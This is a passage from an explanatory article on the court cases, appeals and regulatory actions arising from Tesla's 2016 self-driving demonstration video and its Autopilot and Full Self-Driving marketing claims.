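Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858), and several outside groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other trade groups, argues that the verdict would punish companies for introducing safety features. The plaintiffs had faulted the Model S because it did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, watch the driver with a camera or brake for objects outside its lane. According to the brief, ordinary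 consumers in 2019 did not expect any of these features, and it was well known that a driver using Autopilot had to stay alert.

The video was meant to rebut that last claim. If the appeals court accepts the claim as a matter of law, what Tesla's marketing led people to believe will matter much less.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) focuses on the punitive damages, which the foundation considers baseless because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* criticizes that request and notes that a judge sanctioned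 Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the crash data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending and the July briefs as the latest development.

### What the courts decided about the film

Judges Scott and Bloom both thought that the film itself did not make clear to viewers that it showed future technology. Scott's order was overturned for other reasons. Bloom's ruling stands unless the Eleventh Circuit overturns it, but she decided only that a jury could see the film. She did not find that the film was false, that Tesla meant to deceive anyone, or that the film contributed to McGee's crash.

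The verdict does not show whether the video influenced the jury. The jury had several theories of liability before it, and Tesla argued that nobody can tell which one it accepted. Jurors could have found against Tesla because Autopilot worked on a road it was not designed for, without giving the video any weight. Bloom had dismissed the claim that would have required a decision on whether Tesla misrepresented its cars before the trial began.

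## The dispute over whether Tesla misled people

No jury or appeals court has decided whether the video misled anyone. The question is hard partly because a viewer could take several claims from it: that this Model X drove this route without human input, that Tesla's software could do the same on other roads, that customers' cars could do it too, or that the cars Tesla had just put on sale would do it once the software was ready.

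### Four claims, tested

The claim about the filmed drive is the easiest for Tesla to defend. The team did get a run without an intervention, and nobody has produced evidence that a person steered. But the driver may have used the pedals. If he or she pressed the accelerator even once, Musk's "no human input at all" was false, though the caption would still be roughly right about the steering. The claim is unproven, and Tesla is probably the only party that ever had the data to settle it.

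No evidence shows that the software could have driven as well on roads that Tesla had not prepared for. The team had mapped the route, Musk had allowed hardcoding, and test drivers were taking over about once every three miles. The drive from Los Angeles to New York that Musk promised, "without the need for a single touch", would have been a much harder test. According to the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), issued in a lawsuit by Tesla owners, Musk tweeted in May 2017 that the drive was still on for the end of the year. In May 2019 he tweeted that Tesla "could have gamed" such a journey the year before, but that when it did the drive, every owner with Full Self-Driving would be able to do it too. Critics of the film make the same distinction between preparing a car for one route and building software that can drive anywhere.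 In August 2025 Tesla did not dispute that it had not yet delivered the cross-country capability.

In 2016, customers' cars could not do what the video showed, as Elluswamy confirmed under oath. Tesla responds that the video never claimed they could.

The film's title, "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Teslas", is a claim about hardware. On the press call of 19 October 2016, Musk said that every new car had what it needed for Level 5, naming the cameras and the computing power. In a 2017 tweet about the cross-country drive, he added that it was "just software limited" and that any car built since October 2016 would be able to do it.

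He was wrong about both components. In April 2026 he admitted that even the replacement computer, Hardware 3, was not enough, and told investors that upgraded cars would need new cameras as well as a new computer. He said Tesla would have to set up small factories in big cities to do the work efficiently. Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), written for another owner, quotes the call. Hardware 3 has one-eighth the memory bandwidth of its successor, Hardware 4, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). People can still argue about whether Tesla should have known in 2016 that the hardware would fall short.

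### Tesla's defense

Tesla's defense depends on what people would reasonably have understood at the time. Companies often demonstrate products that they cannot sell yet, and few people who see a prototype at a motor show expect it to be on sale. Elluswamy testified that the film was meant to show what could be built, and a prepared run in good conditions is a normal way to do that.

The caveats in Tesla's blog post from the day before also support its side. Someone who paid for Full Self-Driving that week was buying something Tesla had openly said was unfinished, and a buyer who missed this would have found out on the first drive.

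Tesla also told owners to stay attentive. In a California case about its marketing, its lawyer argued that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that its cars need supervision (Insurance Journal, *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*, 2025). According to Claims Journal, Elluswamy testified that he saw no safety issue with Autopilot if drivers paid attention, but he accepted that they could "fool the system" that monitors their attention.

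Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that won the *Banner* appeal for Tesla, describes the statements at issue in that case as aspirational and adds that they "have since proven true" (*Appellate Victory on Tesla's Autopilot Technology*, 2025). If so, Tesla's 2016 claims were premature rather than false.

### The critics' reply

Andrew McDevitt, who represented Walter Huang's widow and questioned Elluswamy, told Reuters that it was "obviously misleading to feature that video without any disclaimer or asterisk". A short note that the software was a prototype and the route had been mapped would have answered most of this complaint. Tesla could have included it in the video's on-screen text, which said in the present tense that the car was driving itself.

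*Self-Driving Deception*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Musk's tweet with his earlier promise to present the drive as a future capability. It accepts that technology companies often promote capabilities well before they can deliver them, but argues that false promises about cars can kill people. It overstates the evidence when it says Musk pushed engineers to "falsify" the video, since the published emails show only that he allowed hardcoding for a demonstration.

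The caption's mention of "legal reasons" is also a problem for Tesla. The company's promotional materials later suggested that Full Self-Driving was waiting for validation and regulatory approval. But the owners suing in California presented evidence that Tesla had not applied to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in the state, which is a necessary step toward approval. If so, California regulators could not have been causing the delay.

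The narrower problem with the warnings to drivers is that they don't address whether the cars' computer and cameras will be good enough later. A warning to watch the road is a good answer to someone who thought a 2016 Tesla could already drive itself. But Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the owners' case, pointed out that a buyer can believe both that the car has the necessary hardware and that Tesla will switch on self-driving only after regulators approve it. She added that the manuals and contracts described what the cars could do at the time. Her reasoning, which the law blog post *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) quotes from her order, is convincing.

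### Whether time has vindicated the film

Customers' cars first handled traffic lights in April 2020, three and a half years after the film. Migliaccio & Rathod list an Electrek report, dated 24 April, on the feature's release. Tesla has since added steering on city streets to the Full Self-Driving package, and 1.7 million people worldwide now pay for it, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a report on Tesla's shareholder meeting of 3 December 2026. The owner of a recent Tesla could probably repeat most of the filmed drive today, but would have to watch the road throughout. 快科技 notes that version 15 of the software, which Tesla began releasing on 21 November 2026, still requires this.

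Tesla also carries passengers with nobody driving. 刘 reports that Tesla's Robotaxi service covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, and that in Austin and Dallas it includes the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. This goes beyond what the film showed, because a person sat in the driver's seat for nearly all of it.

The service has tight limits, however. Lambert wrote in October that most of the zones covered small parts of their cities, and the cars kept to low-speed routes and largely avoided highways (*Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, 2026). When a Cybercab gets stuck, Tesla's staff move it remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

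In the Bay Area, where Tesla shot the film, every Robotaxi still has a safety driver because California requires one. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give the state the data that driverless operators must provide. So ten years after the film, the person in the driver's seat is there for a legal reason, but one that Tesla could address by sharing that data.

In 2016 Tesla promised that its cars would drive themselves in "almost all circumstances", but customers' own cars cannot yet drive unsupervised anywhere. Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, said in October 2026 that they would be able to around the second quarter of 2027. He described owners adding their cars to Tesla's managed fleet, so the cars would drive themselves only where Robotaxi already operates.

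Cars sold in 2016 cannot do this with their original hardware or with Hardware 3. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reported that on the October call Tesla passed over a shareholder question about when Hardware 3 owners would learn whether they would get a free upgrade, though it answered lower-ranked questions. At the December meeting Musk agreed that these owners could move their Full Self-Driving purchase to a new car and get a discount, but he gave no amount, date or conditions. The offer may appeal to owners who want another Tesla, but it does not upgrade the cars that Tesla said already had the necessary hardware.

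Quinn Emanuel's claim is therefore true only of the broad prediction that Tesla could one day build a car that drives without a human, and even there it was premature. In the same article, from May 2025, the firm calls Autopilot a "nearly fully autonomous driving system". In January of that year, Musk had told investors that Tesla would have to replace Hardware 3 computers for people who had bought Full Self-Driving. Later progress also has no bearing on whether a statement about what a car was doing in 2016 was true.

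### Investors, owners and a crash victim's family

Two pension and benefit funds for public employees in Oakland County sued Tesla and Musk over statements made between 2019 and 2023. The film predates those statements, but Tesla successfully used a similar defense. On 2 December 2025, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the dismissal of the suit, *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*. The panel found that the funds had not adequately alleged that the statements were false or that Tesla and Musk had been deliberately reckless. It found that at least four of Musk's eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the funds had alleged nothing to show he did not believe them.

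Musk had said the technology was "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges held that this did not suggest full autonomy, because he had also said that he still had to intervene. A car can complete one drive without help and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised. The 2016 film did not tell viewers that the technology still needed human intervention.

The Ninth Circuit panel refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). The ruling is good support for Tesla's view that missed predictions are not lies. It is weaker support for Tesla against consumer claims, because investors must allege at the outset specific facts that point strongly to fraudulent intent, which is an unusually strict standard.

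The California owners' case directly concerns statements Tesla made in October 2016. Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving in early 2017, and he says he relied on the hardware claim and the promised cross-country drive. He is not suing over the Paint It Black video, but Lin noted in the order that a video of a Tesla driving autonomously had been on the company's website since about October 2016 and was still there in August 2025.

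In that order, Lin allowed LoSavio to represent other Californians who had bought Full Self-Driving between 20 October 2016 and 31 July 2024. Tesla sells directly to customers and does no traditional advertising, so she inferred that almost all of them would have read about the product on its website, which carried the hardware claim until August 2024. She did not accept that almost all of them would have seen the cross-country promise, which Musk had made only four times. His 2017 tweet about it had drawn around 300 engagements.

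The Ninth Circuit threw out her order on 16 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The judges held that the owners could not show every buyer had seen the statement. What real buyers had seen mattered a great deal here, unlike in *Benavides*. The court did not decide whether the hardware claim was deceptive, and the case is still pending. The owners have asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard and let them proceed as a group, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

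A fraud claim against Tesla nearly went to a jury in the case of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old who died in 2019 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his father's car in Alameda County, California. In March 2025, Judge Rebekah Evenson ruled that a jury could decide whether the Tesla's driver had relied on false claims by Musk and the company about what Autopilot could do. *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, an account of the ruling by the family's lawyers at Singleton Schreiber, does not mention the 2016 video. According to the firm, Evenson also accepted that Tesla can be liable to crash victims who never heard its marketing.

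This may have been a stronger deception case than *Benavides*, in which McGee knew his car was not self-driving. But Tesla settled it confidentially in September 2025, about a month before the trial date, Claims Journal reported. Tesla also settled the Mendoza case, in which Judge Chhabria had let similar claims about Musk's statements proceed, according to Electrek.

### Regulators and prosecutors

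California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has gone further than any court in finding that Tesla misled consumers, though its case was about product names, not the film. It argued that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" falsely implied that the cars drove themselves. After a five-day hearing in 2025, Judge Juliet Cox found that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" broke state law. She wrote that the naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026). She rejected Tesla's argument that it had always told owners to supervise the car.

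Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV adopted her findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. It permanently set aside the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before a sales suspension would begin. Tesla complied and avoided the suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*.

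Tesla has since dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe, after Germany called it misleading. In the United States, it sells the product as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). "Supervised" is the kind of qualification that McDevitt found missing from the film.

Federal authorities have not publicly settled whether Tesla misled people. The NHTSA investigation open when the film came out concerned how well the technology worked. The Justice Department began a criminal investigation in 2021 into Tesla's claims that its cars can drive themselves, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal. The department has not announced any charges, and it is not publicly known whether its investigators examined the 2016 film.
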